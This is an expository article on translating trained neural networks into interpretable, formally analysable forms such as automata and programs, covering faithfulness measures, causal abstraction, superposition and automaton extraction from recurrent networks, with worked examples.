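# Refactoring neural networks into interpretable, formally analysable representations, and the behaviour lost in translation

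## What it means to refactor a neural network

Refactoring a neural network means re-expressing it, after training, in a form that is easier to analyse while trying to keep its behaviour. Programmers use the word for tidying code without changing what the code does. A neural network is a worse starting point than untidy code because it is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, are set by automatic training, and nobody chose them or wrote down what they are for. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the job to turning a compiled program back into source code that a human can read. The trained network is the *original*, and the simpler object meant to stand in for it is the *translation*. The idea is older than language models, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work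 from the 1990s that extracted finite automata from small networks.

People want to refactor neural networks because, as Barez and colleagues argue, testing can show that a network has an ability but never that it lacks one, and a guarantee about untested inputs has to be based on knowledge of how the network works internally. Much of the case for verified AI systems also depends on translations precise enough to support a mathematical proof.

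### A network that tracks parity

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to read a string of 0s and 1s and report, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd. A recurrent network processes its input one step at a time and carries a hidden state forward. The final network's hidden state is a single number, and it made no errors in testing. Their software, MIPS, turned the network into a short Python program whose key line sets the new state to the old state XOR the current bit, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. This program is a two-state automaton that starts in "even", switches state when it reads a 1, and keeps its state when it reads a 0.

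It may not be obvious how weights can do this. Write $h$ for the hidden number, $b$ for the incoming bit, and ReLU for the function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Two units are enough:

$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(h+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h+b-1)$$

If $h$ and $b$ are both 0 the result is 0, if one of them is 1 it is 1, and if both are 1 it is 2 − 2 = 0. Call this the sum network. A difference network does the same job with other weights:

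$$h_{\text{new}} = \text{ReLU}(h-b) + \text{ReLU}(b-h)$$

The two networks give identical outputs on inputs of 0s and 1s, but they compute them differently. If we set the second unit of each to zero, which researchers call ablation, the sum network gives wrong answers only when $h$ and $b$ are both 1, and the difference network only when $h$ is 0 and $b$ is 1. The automaton matches both networks in their outputs and in the state they carry between steps, but it doesn't describe how either network computes a single step.

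Trained networks are more ambiguous than this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on the XOR of two bits, then counted the explanations that fit. They found 85 subnetworks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly when run alone. On average, the neurons in each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for parts of the network that could implement each one, requiring interventions on the network to have the same effect as interventions on the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The count fell, though not to one, when they trained a network on several tasks at once. Whether the same holds for very large models is an open question.

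Méloux and colleagues allow that it may not matter which explanation is right if the goal is only to predict or steer the network. But networks with matching outputs can still work very differently inside. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, some by sorting the list and some by counting duplicates. All 600 variants scored above 96%, but comparing their internal activity still separated them. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average against one another and 0.01 against the counting ones.

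If two systems produce the same output for every input they will ever receive, differences in their internal structure don't affect behaviour. Those differences matter when someone modifies the network, or when people have checked agreement on only some of the inputs, as is nearly always the case.

### Testing and proof

Formal reasoning requires a precise object, a precise property, and a proof that covers every input in a stated set. In the parity automaton, a simple example, the object is the update rule and the property is that the state is "odd" exactly when the string so far holds an odd number of 1s. Two states and two possible bits give four cases to check. If all four hold, induction extends the property to strings of every length, whereas testing can cover only finitely many strings.

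Proving the same thing about the network takes more care. Suppose training left a small error in the sum network, a constant 0.001 added at each step, and the output is "odd" whenever $h$ exceeds 0.5. The rest of the formula never magnifies an error in $h$, so after $n$ steps the hidden number is at most 0.001 × $n$ from its correct value. The network and the automaton therefore agree on every string of up to 499 bits. But after 501 zeros, the hidden number reaches 0.501, and the network outputs "odd" although the string contains no 1s.

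The *declared domain* of a claim of agreement is the set of inputs it covers, which here must include only inputs shorter than 501 bits. The benchmark lists that Michaud and colleagues used are ten or twenty items long, too short to reveal the fault. Their method also includes a clean-up step that rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. Applied here, this step would delete the stray constant. The resulting program would compute parity correctly where the network fails, making it a less faithful translation.

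In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) studied networks built so that their computation can be written out as Python code. One task was to label each item in a list with the number of times it occurs, so that 1, 5, 1, 2 becomes 2, 1, 2, 1. One program scored 100% on a sampled test set, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six at every position. Its code shows that it does count to seven but can't output that answer, because no training example had seven as an answer and so seven was missing from its output labels.

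Tests can miss failures like this because they are rare. Lee and colleagues ran a second model of the same layout on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols, and it got 42 of them wrong, about one in 8,000. A test that drew 2,000 of those lists uniformly at random would miss all 42 nearly four times in five. They then retrained five models on data with more large counts, and all five answered every list correctly. Running every input can prove a model correct on a finite domain, but this check doesn't show whether the models are correct on lists of eight values.

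Going further requires reasoning about structure, as with the four cases of the automaton. Michaud and colleagues did this for a program they extracted from a network trained on binary addition. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the program correctly adds any binary numbers, including those outside the test set. The proof covers only the program, so the claim that the network does the same needs separate evidence.

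### What is inside a transformer

Most of this work is ultimately aimed at language models, which are transformers. A transformer first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers. At each token's position, this vector is the starting value of a running total called the *residual stream*. Every layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

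Layers come in two kinds, which alternate. Attention layers move information between positions, and they consist of *attention heads* that work in parallel. From the stream vector $x_i$ at each position, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value, each by multiplying $x_i$ by a weight matrix. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ it can draw on, and a function called softmax turns the match scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The head's output is a weighted mixture of the values:

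$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

Query-key matching determines where information comes from, while value copying, through the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what information arrives. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable, so an analyst can study them one at a time.

The other kind of layer, the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Before each layer, *layer normalisation* rescales the stream vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so the effect of any one component depends on all the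 others. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into *logits*, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities for the next token.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues could expand a one-layer transformer into a sum of separate paths from input token to logit. The path that skips every layer mostly holds statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The expanded form is mathematically equal to the original, so this refactoring loses nothing. However, they left out the MLP layers, which they wrote they had had much less success in understanding.

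### Why single neurons are hard to read

Researchers who tried to describe networks one neuron at a time found that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Attention heads have the same problem, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field by some thirty researchers.

The leading explanation is *superposition*. A *feature* is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that can be interpreted as representing one thing, and a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal example that stores two features in one number. Each feature is 0 or 1, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU($h$) recovers the first feature and ReLU($-h$) the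 second, except when both are present, because they cancel and $h$ is 0. If each feature is independently present on one input in a hundred, both are present on one in ten thousand, and the readout captures about 99% of the variation in each feature. A linear readout captures at most 50%, however rare the features are.

Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way, as arrows 120 degrees apart. ReLU recovers any one of them exactly when it occurs alone. When all three occur with equal strength, they sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from all three being absent. Packing works because each feature is usually absent, but it fails on unusual combinations, which is a problem for guarantees that must cover every input.

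Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two orthogonal features are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Some of the evidence may also reflect shared vocabulary, since a neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may simply respond to the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) attributes most of the sharing it measured between word senses to this. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks but called it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones, and Sharkey and colleagues still leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or just useful. Either way, individual neurons are the wrong basic units for translating a network into an interpretable form.

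### Three demands that pull against each other

A useful translation should be readable, faithful, and small enough to reason about. *Faithfulness* is how closely the translation matches the original, either in outputs or in internal computation, and claims of faithfulness should specify which. Each of these requirements is easy to meet alone. A copy of the network is perfectly faithful but no easier to understand. A table giving the parity of every string of up to twenty bits is faithful for those strings, and each row is readable, but it has about two million rows. The two-state automaton meets all three requirements because parity has a very short description and the network happened to learn it. Nobody knows whether most of what a language model does has a short description.

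Making a network's internal activity readable can worsen its performance. Sharkey and colleagues report an experiment that replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activity as a few active features out of many, in this case 16 million. The altered model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. A larger dictionary of features would reduce the error, but in the limit it would have one feature per data point and explain nothing.

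A translation into ordinary code can still be too large to analyse fully. The Python programs that Lee and colleagues extracted for ranking values by frequency each ran to over 2,000 lines. The researchers could read any line and trace why a particular answer was wrong, but they did not recover the full algorithm. Automatic proof reached its limit sooner. On a related counting task, their solver, a program that either proves a formula has no counterexample or returns one, took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished after eight hours for inputs of length eight.

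Researchers translate neural networks in several ways. They turn recurrent networks into automata and short programs, and they rewrite transformers as programs. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. In language models, researchers replace layers with sparse, readable substitutes. Others split the weights into simple components or train networks with few weights from the start. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that attempts at proof still work only on small models.

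## Deciding what "behaves like the original" should mean

Anyone who claims that a translation behaves like the original has chosen, explicitly or not, which inputs count, which part of the output to compare, how much difference to tolerate, and whether the internal steps must also correspond.

Which of two translations counts as more faithful can depend on which outputs are compared. Suppose a language model reads "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to" and gives "Anna" a probability of 50%, "the" 30% and "Ben" 5%. One translation gives "Anna" 40%, "Ben" 35% and "the" 10%. Its top answer matches the original's, but if a program draws the next word at random from these probabilities, as chatbots usually do, it will pick "Ben" seven times as often as it would with the original. Another translation gives "the" 45%, "Anna" 40% and "Ben" 4%. Its top answer differs from the original's, although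 its probabilities are closer. Researchers who study how models pick the right name often compare only the scores of the two names, and by that test both translations match the original because they score "Anna" above "Ben".

### Agreement in outputs

Write $f$ for the original and $g$ for the translation. The most demanding choice is to compare the full probability distributions, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical:

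$$D(f \,\|\, g)(x) = \sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{f(y \mid x)}{g(y \mid x)}$$

Researchers normally report its average over many inputs, so a large divergence on a few of them can disappear into a small number.

*Match accuracy* is simpler and more common. It is the share of inputs, drawn from some distribution $\mathcal{D}$, on which the top answers agree:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\arg\max f(x) = \arg\max g(x)\big]$$

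The rate at which two systems give the same answer doesn't reflect how confident either system was, and it weights inputs by how often they occur. Even if a test on $n$ random inputs finds no mismatch, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Two systems can also agree simply because both are right. Any two programs that each get 99% of a task right must agree on at least 98% of it, however differently they work.

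A stronger claim covers every input in a declared domain $X$ but only one decision:

$$\pi(f(x)) = \pi(g(x)) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Here $\pi$ is a projection, a function that keeps the part of the output we care about, such as which of two names scores higher. The equation must hold for everything in $X$ and does not apply outside it. Anything $\pi$ discards can differ freely, so the word "the" could score higher than both names and the equation would still hold.

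Where the numbers themselves matter, the usual notion is *delta-equivalence*, which says that no output ever differs by more than $\delta$:

$$\max_i |f_i(x) - g_i(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Sun and Toneva define a faithful interpretation by a condition of this form, with an error of at most $\eta$ across a task's inputs. The set $X$ can be continuous, for example all images whose pixels have brightness between 0 and 1. Nobody can test every input in such a set, so proving that the condition holds requires a mathematical argument or a solver.

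Delta-equivalence doesn't guarantee equal decisions. If the original scores Anna at 8.0 and Ben at 7.5, and each score can move by 0.3, their order can flip. The decision is safe only where the original's margin exceeds $2\delta$. If the inputs form a connected set, the scores vary continuously and the decision changes somewhere, then the margin must reach zero at some input, so no positive $\delta$ guarantees the same decision everywhere. The converse also fails, because doubling every score preserves the ranking but can change the scores by more than $\delta$.

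### Agreement under intervention

None of these notions covers a network's internal workings. The sum and difference parity networks from the previous section match under all of them on strings of 0s and 1s, yet they fail on different inputs when a unit is removed. *Causal abstraction* is the main attempt to define a match that includes those workings. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat both the network and the proposed algorithm as systems of variables that an experimenter can set by hand. The algorithm is a faithful description if setting one of its variables has the same effect as setting the corresponding neurons in the network.

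Their example is a task with four shapes. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes $Y_1$, whether the first two shapes are equal, then $Y_2$, whether the last two are, and answers "yes" if $Y_1 = Y_2$. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to do the same. Here is a version cut down to one number per shape, with triangle = 1, square = 2 and pentagon = 3. For shapes $a, b, c, d$, the first layer has four neurons:

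$$\text{ReLU}(a-b),\quad \text{ReLU}(b-a),\quad \text{ReLU}(c-d),\quad \text{ReLU}(d-c)$$

The outputs of the first two neurons add up to $p = |a-b|$, and those of the last two add up to $q = |c-d|$. Later layers compute the score $s = |p-q| - 0.9\,(p+q)$, and the network outputs "no" when $s$ is positive. The hypothesis is that the first two neurons correspond to $Y_1$.

An *interchange intervention* tests this with two inputs, a base and a source. Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square). Its neurons are 0, 0, 0, 1, so the score is $s = 1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the answer is "no". The source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), which gives 1, 0, 0, 0. We then run the base again, but overwrite the first two neurons with their values from the source. The layer becomes 1, 0, 0, 1, so $s = 0 - 1.8 = -1.8$ and the answer changes to "yes".

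The same swap in the algorithm keeps $Y_2$ = false from the base and takes $Y_1$ = false from the source. They are equal, so the algorithm also answers "yes". The network has given the answer the algorithm predicts in a situation that no ordinary input produced. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the two agree:

$$\Pr_{b,\,s}\big[\, f_{N \leftarrow N(s)}(b) = A_{Y \leftarrow Y(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

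Here $A$ is the algorithm, $b$ the base, $s$ now the source, and $N$ the neurons matched to the variable $Y$. If base and source are always the same input, this only requires the network and algorithm to give the same output. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, 81² pairs of base and source, and 81³ combinations when $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ take their values from different sources. Geiger and colleagues used a program to check that their network and algorithm agree on all of these.

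They also define a graded version, in which the analyst picks a distance measure, a distribution over interventions, and a way to summarise the distances. Taking the average gives something like match accuracy, and the maximum gives a worst-case guarantee like delta-equivalence.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under all corresponding interventions without establishing where each variable is located. *Constructive* causal abstraction settles the location by assigning each variable of the algorithm its own non-overlapping block of the network. In trained networks, those blocks are rarely sets of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, therefore learns a rotation of a layer's activity, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation until the swaps have the effect that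 the algorithm predicts. It matters a great deal how flexible this learned transformation is allowed to be.

### Checking every step

Interchange interventions compare final answers, so they test the intermediate steps only indirectly. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) compares the steps themselves, using abstract interpretation, an idea from program analysis. An analyst who wants to know whether a program can divide by zero may track only the sign of each number, because a positive times a negative is negative whatever the exact values are. Abstract interpretation uses an abstraction function $\alpha$, which maps exact values to simplified ones, and a concretisation function $\gamma$, which maps back.

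For a network, $\alpha$ turns a vector of activity into symbols that a person can read, and $\gamma$ turns symbols into a vector that the network can use. Cut the network into components $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and the translation into matching components $g_1, g_2, \dots$. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ components in sequence and $f_{>i}$ for the rest. Each of the four axioms is an equation that must hold with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ on a random input $x$, for every $i$:

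| Axiom | Equation |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(f_{\le i}(x)) = g_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(f_{\le i}(x)) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(f_{\le i-1}(x)))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $f(x) = f_{>i}(\gamma_i(g_{\le i}(\alpha_0(x))))$ |
| Component replaceability | $f(x) = f_{>i}(\gamma_i(g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(f_{\le i-1}(x)))))$ |

The equivalence axioms require that the translation predict the network's internal state. The replaceability axioms require that the network still give its usual answer after someone splices part of the translation into it. The prefix versions of these axioms apply to the translation run from the start, and the component versions apply to a single step given correct input. Both versions are necessary because errors accumulate. Ten components that are each wrong 5% of the time could together be wrong half the time.

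Palumbo and colleagues tried this on a two-layer transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT. The input is a list of ten clauses such as "$x_0$ or not $x_3$", over up to five variables, and the task is to determine whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. The network was right on 99.76% of test formulas. The researchers concluded from its attention patterns that the first layer collects the two halves of each clause at the position of the second half. The second layer then does something close to a brute-force search over the 32 possible assignments of five variables. Of its 512 MLP neurons, 34 activate depending on which assignments satisfy the formula, and strong activity in any one of them is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable".

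In the first step, the translation's list of clauses matched the network's on every test formula, which bounds the error at 0.004%, provided that "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If the order has to match, the error is 85%. Ignoring the order is a judgment call, but a reasonable one, because order makes no difference to satisfiability and barely affects the second layer. Splicing the clause list back into the network changed its final answer on about 4% of formulas.

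For the 34 neurons the researchers compared two descriptions. The simple one gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that it will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that some assignments make a neuron less active. The error rates are upper ends of 95% confidence intervals:

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
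| Wrong prediction of the 34 neurons' state | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Different final answer after splicing in the prediction | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same, without boosting the active neurons | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists reproduce answers better but describe what happens inside the network less well, so an analyst who looked only at outputs would choose them. The low figures in the second row depend on $\gamma$ setting each active neuron to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without that boost, the splice fails far more often.

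The 0.29% is also less impressive than it looks. The network is right 99.76% of the time, so a textbook 2-SAT algorithm written without knowledge of the network would disagree with it on only about 0.24% of such formulas. Output agreement at this level can't show whether the translation describes this network or only the task. The evidence that it describes the network comes from the internal comparisons, where it does worst.

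Whether an interpretation satisfies the axioms depends on how finely $\alpha$ distinguishes states. Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a known interpretation of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. The network's intermediate values are continuous, so the analyst has to group them rather than require exact equality. They found no mismatches when they treated values as equal if they had the same effect downstream, but the second component failed on every input when they rounded values to one decimal place instead. They regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Because the axioms are probabilities over a distribution, passing them does not guarantee that the interpretation holds for any particular input.

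### Many translations can pass the same test

A test is most useful if only one explanation can pass it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits (subnetworks that reproduce the behaviour on their own) in a tiny XOR network, then repeated the count on networks of different sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. The median number of ways to place a known algorithm in the network with perfect interchange accuracy rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

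This has already caused problems in practice. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that published contradictory mechanisms for the same model on the same algorithmic task. The choice of test can cause further disagreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the analysis of circuits along seven axes, using only defensible choices, and concluded that the evidence did not survive these changes.

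The most damaging result concerns the freedom to re-express a layer's activity before swapping parts of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if this re-expression can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
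- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

The rough argument is that a layer's activity identifies the input, so a complicated enough function can recover the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and write it into some coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no real input produces. The function can map such a combination to any state, so it can be chosen to map it to one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The swap then reveals nothing about how the network computes its answer, because the function itself carries out the algorithm.

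The experiments went further than the theorem, since they included networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used language models from the Pythia family and sentences like the one about Anna and Ben. The algorithm under test checks which name is repeated and picks the other. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The fit was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only for the trained model. On the four-shapes task, rotations fitted well in early layers and badly in the third. This difference, which looks like evidence about where the network computes equality, disappeared with flexible maps.

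A flexible map doesn't always succeed in practice. One of the three algorithms Sutter and colleagues tried on the four-shapes task stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, probably because even the flexible map was too small. Accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data, because the map had memorised that data. This suggests that testing maps on unseen data could be a defence, but it leaves open how much flexibility to allow. The theorem doesn't apply to rotations, but some networks appear to store information in ways that no rotation can isolate. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to settle this trade-off.

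### Comparing networks instead of explanations

Sun and Toneva respond to this ambiguity by asking the easier question of whether two networks have the same interpretation, whatever it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so their procedure samples some by making variants of each of the two networks, altering components that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether each variant's internal activity is more similar to that of the network it came from or to that of the other network. The score is 0 if variants are always closer to the network they came from, and 1 if they are equally likely to be closer to either, in which case the two networks count as equivalent.

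On the name-completion task, pairs of networks within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73 on average, pairs within the Pythia family scored 0.92, and pairs across the families scored 0.13. That fits earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in each family. If this pattern holds up, a researcher could study Pythia's 160-million-parameter model and apply the result to the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Sun and Toneva also prove upper and lower bounds that relate this kind of similarity to the distance between interpretations. The upper bound becomes loose when an interpretation is so general that very different networks implement it. The definition depends on which mappings between network and interpretation the researcher permits, and permitting all of them brings back the problem that Sutter and colleagues found. A high score can't validate a translation by itself, because the procedure never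 produces one, and someone still has to interpret one of the two networks correctly.

### Whether a useful explanation has to be unique

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think the search for one true decomposition is a mistake. Biologists describe the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules without asking which description is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, control and causal understanding for the purpose at hand.

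That solves part of the problem. Organs and molecules are compatible descriptions at different levels, but Méloux and colleagues fixed the level and the purpose and still found explanations that contradict each other. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two minimal explanations are mirror images under a symmetry of the model, so any preference that respects the symmetry must rank them equally.

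Which explanation is right still matters for inputs outside the declared domain and for what happens after more training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes this argument in reply to Sutter and colleagues. It accepts that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some mapping can fit to it, but argues that a good explanation also predicts what the network will do with inputs that nobody used to find the explanation. For example, a network that really checks whether a price lies between two limits should still work when the price is in Turkish lira. The paper cites experiments in which variables found using only rotations helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task. By this standard, the maps that fitted an algorithm to untrained language models explain very little, since one failed when given new names.

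## Turning recurrent networks into automata and code

Recurrent networks were the first that researchers turned into automata, because the two have the same structure. At each step a recurrent network computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad y_t = g(h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input symbol, $h_t$ the hidden state and $y_t$ the output. The functions $f$ and $g$ stay the same throughout. If two input strings lead to the same hidden state, the network will respond identically to anything that follows them. A *deterministic finite automaton* works the same way, except that it has a finite list of states and a table giving the next state for each state and symbol. Extracting one means sorting the network's hidden vectors into finitely many groups whose members behave alike from then on.

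A 1996 theorem by Casey, cited in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), gives some reason to expect such groups. By this theorem, a recurrent network that robustly models a regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its hidden states to correspond to that language's automaton.

### Clustering the hidden states

Giles and colleagues proposed clustering hidden states in the early 1990s. In Omlin and Giles's 1996 version, the analyst divides each hidden unit's range into $q$ equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. A search then feeds the network one symbol at a time from its starting state. The first hidden state to land in a box represents the whole box, so its output and transitions become the box's entries in the automaton's table.

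This method worked on small networks trained on artificial languages, but it guarantees very little, because other vectors in the same box may behave differently. For example, the parity network from the first section has a hidden number that drifts upward by 0.001 at each step. If we cut its range at 0.5 and start from 0, reading a 0 leads to 0.001, in the same box, and reading a 1 leads to 1.001, in the other box. The method returns the correct two-state parity automaton, which does not reproduce the network's failure on 501 zeros.

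It also scales badly, since 50 hidden numbers with only two intervals each give $2^{50}$ boxes, about a million billion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, ran the method on networks of that size and larger. It did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states. They also tried k-means, which sorts the vectors into a preset number of clusters. On networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, it produced automata that were only roughly correct, up to three levels of nesting.

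### Queries and counterexamples

Weiss and colleagues instead used $L^*$, an algorithm Angluin published in 1987. It learns an automaton by making two kinds of query to a teacher. In a *membership query*, it asks whether a given string is in the language. In an *equivalence query*, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher must either confirm it or supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

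Suppose the language is all strings with an odd number of 1s. $L^*$ first queries the empty string, 0 and 1, and the teacher answers no, no and yes. The empty string and 1 need different states because their answers differ. $L^*$ then queries 10 and 11, and the teacher answers yes and no. Every transition now has a destination, so the algorithm proposes the two-state parity automaton. If the language is regular and the teacher always answers correctly, $L^*$ ends with the smallest automaton for it. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of the algorithm.

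We can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Equivalence queries are harder because they concern infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues approximate the answer by comparing the $L^*$ automaton with a second, cruder one, which they build by grouping the network's hidden states, starting from a single group. When the two automata disagree about a string, the method runs the network on it to see which is right. If the $L^*$ automaton was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the cruder one was wrong, the method splits one of its groups and restarts the comparison.

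Every counterexample found this way is a real disagreement with the network, so the extracted automaton never has more states than the network's behaviour requires. But Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network. On the drifting parity network, the method would split the hidden numbers near 0.5, find that both automata compute parity, and stop after trying strings of one or two symbols.

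The method did well when a small automaton existed. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small test languages, in under two seconds each. On 54 networks trained on random regular languages, it extracted exactly the intended language 36 times. In one case it stopped too early, with a two-state automaton that was a poor match. No finite automaton is fully correct for balanced parentheses, but the extracted ones handled nesting up to depth eight and had a match accuracy of 99.98% on the training strings. When the researchers searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata handled nesting only to depths of two and three.

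The search also found errors that testing had missed. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which contain no @ sign. A random search found no errors in 400 seconds. However, the method never produced a usable automaton for this network. The largest automaton it proposed had 134 states and close to random accuracy on the training strings.

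### When a network contains an automaton

Whether a network yields a small automaton depends partly on its training. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network with 100 hidden units to compute the parity of every string of up to ten bits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate state for each string, which amounts to memorising the answers. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, eventually leaving a finite automaton. The network then became accurate at every length tested, up to 10,000 bits.

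They attribute this to the output varying smoothly with the hidden state. If two strings need the same output and one already produces it, moving the other string's hidden vector closer to the first's also improves the other string's output, so training can pull the two vectors together. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and in every pair the two strings required the same outputs for all possible continuations. Not all such pairs merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states. A standard minimisation algorithm then reduced it to the two-state parity machine.

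Merging required enough training data and small enough initial weights. Otherwise the network kept its tree, fitted the training data perfectly, and did no better than chance on strings of 100 bits. Such a network contains no short algorithm to extract, and this cannot be detected from its training accuracy. The theory is simplified, since it considers only pairs of nearby hidden vectors and ignores larger-scale effects.

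### From hidden states to Python

An automaton must list every state, which is impractical for much of arithmetic. A network that outputs the sum of the last seven numbers has to remember the previous six. If each is an integer from 0 to 99, the automaton needs a trillion states. MIPS, the software by Michaud and colleagues that produced the parity program, avoids listing states. It searches for integers or bits encoded in the hidden states, then for formulas that update them.

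It first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. For each candidate size, it trains five networks from different random starting weights and accepts one that gets all 65,536 samples in a test batch right. Sixteen of the 62 benchmark tasks needed a hidden state of only one number, and the most demanding task needed 81.

The weights of the chosen network usually look random, partly because the same behaviour can be written in many coordinate systems. Suppose the update is $h_t = Wh_{t-1} + Vx_t + b$ and the readout depends on $Uh_t$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $h$ by $Ah$ gives the same outputs if the weights change to match:

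$$W \to AWA^{-1}, \quad V \to AV, \quad b \to Ab, \quad U \to UA^{-1}$$

MIPS picks an $A$ that makes $W$ as close to diagonal as possible, so that the hidden numbers interact little, and then simplifies $V$ and $b$. These steps preserve the network's behaviour up to numerical error, but the final step, the rounding described in the first section, changes the network.

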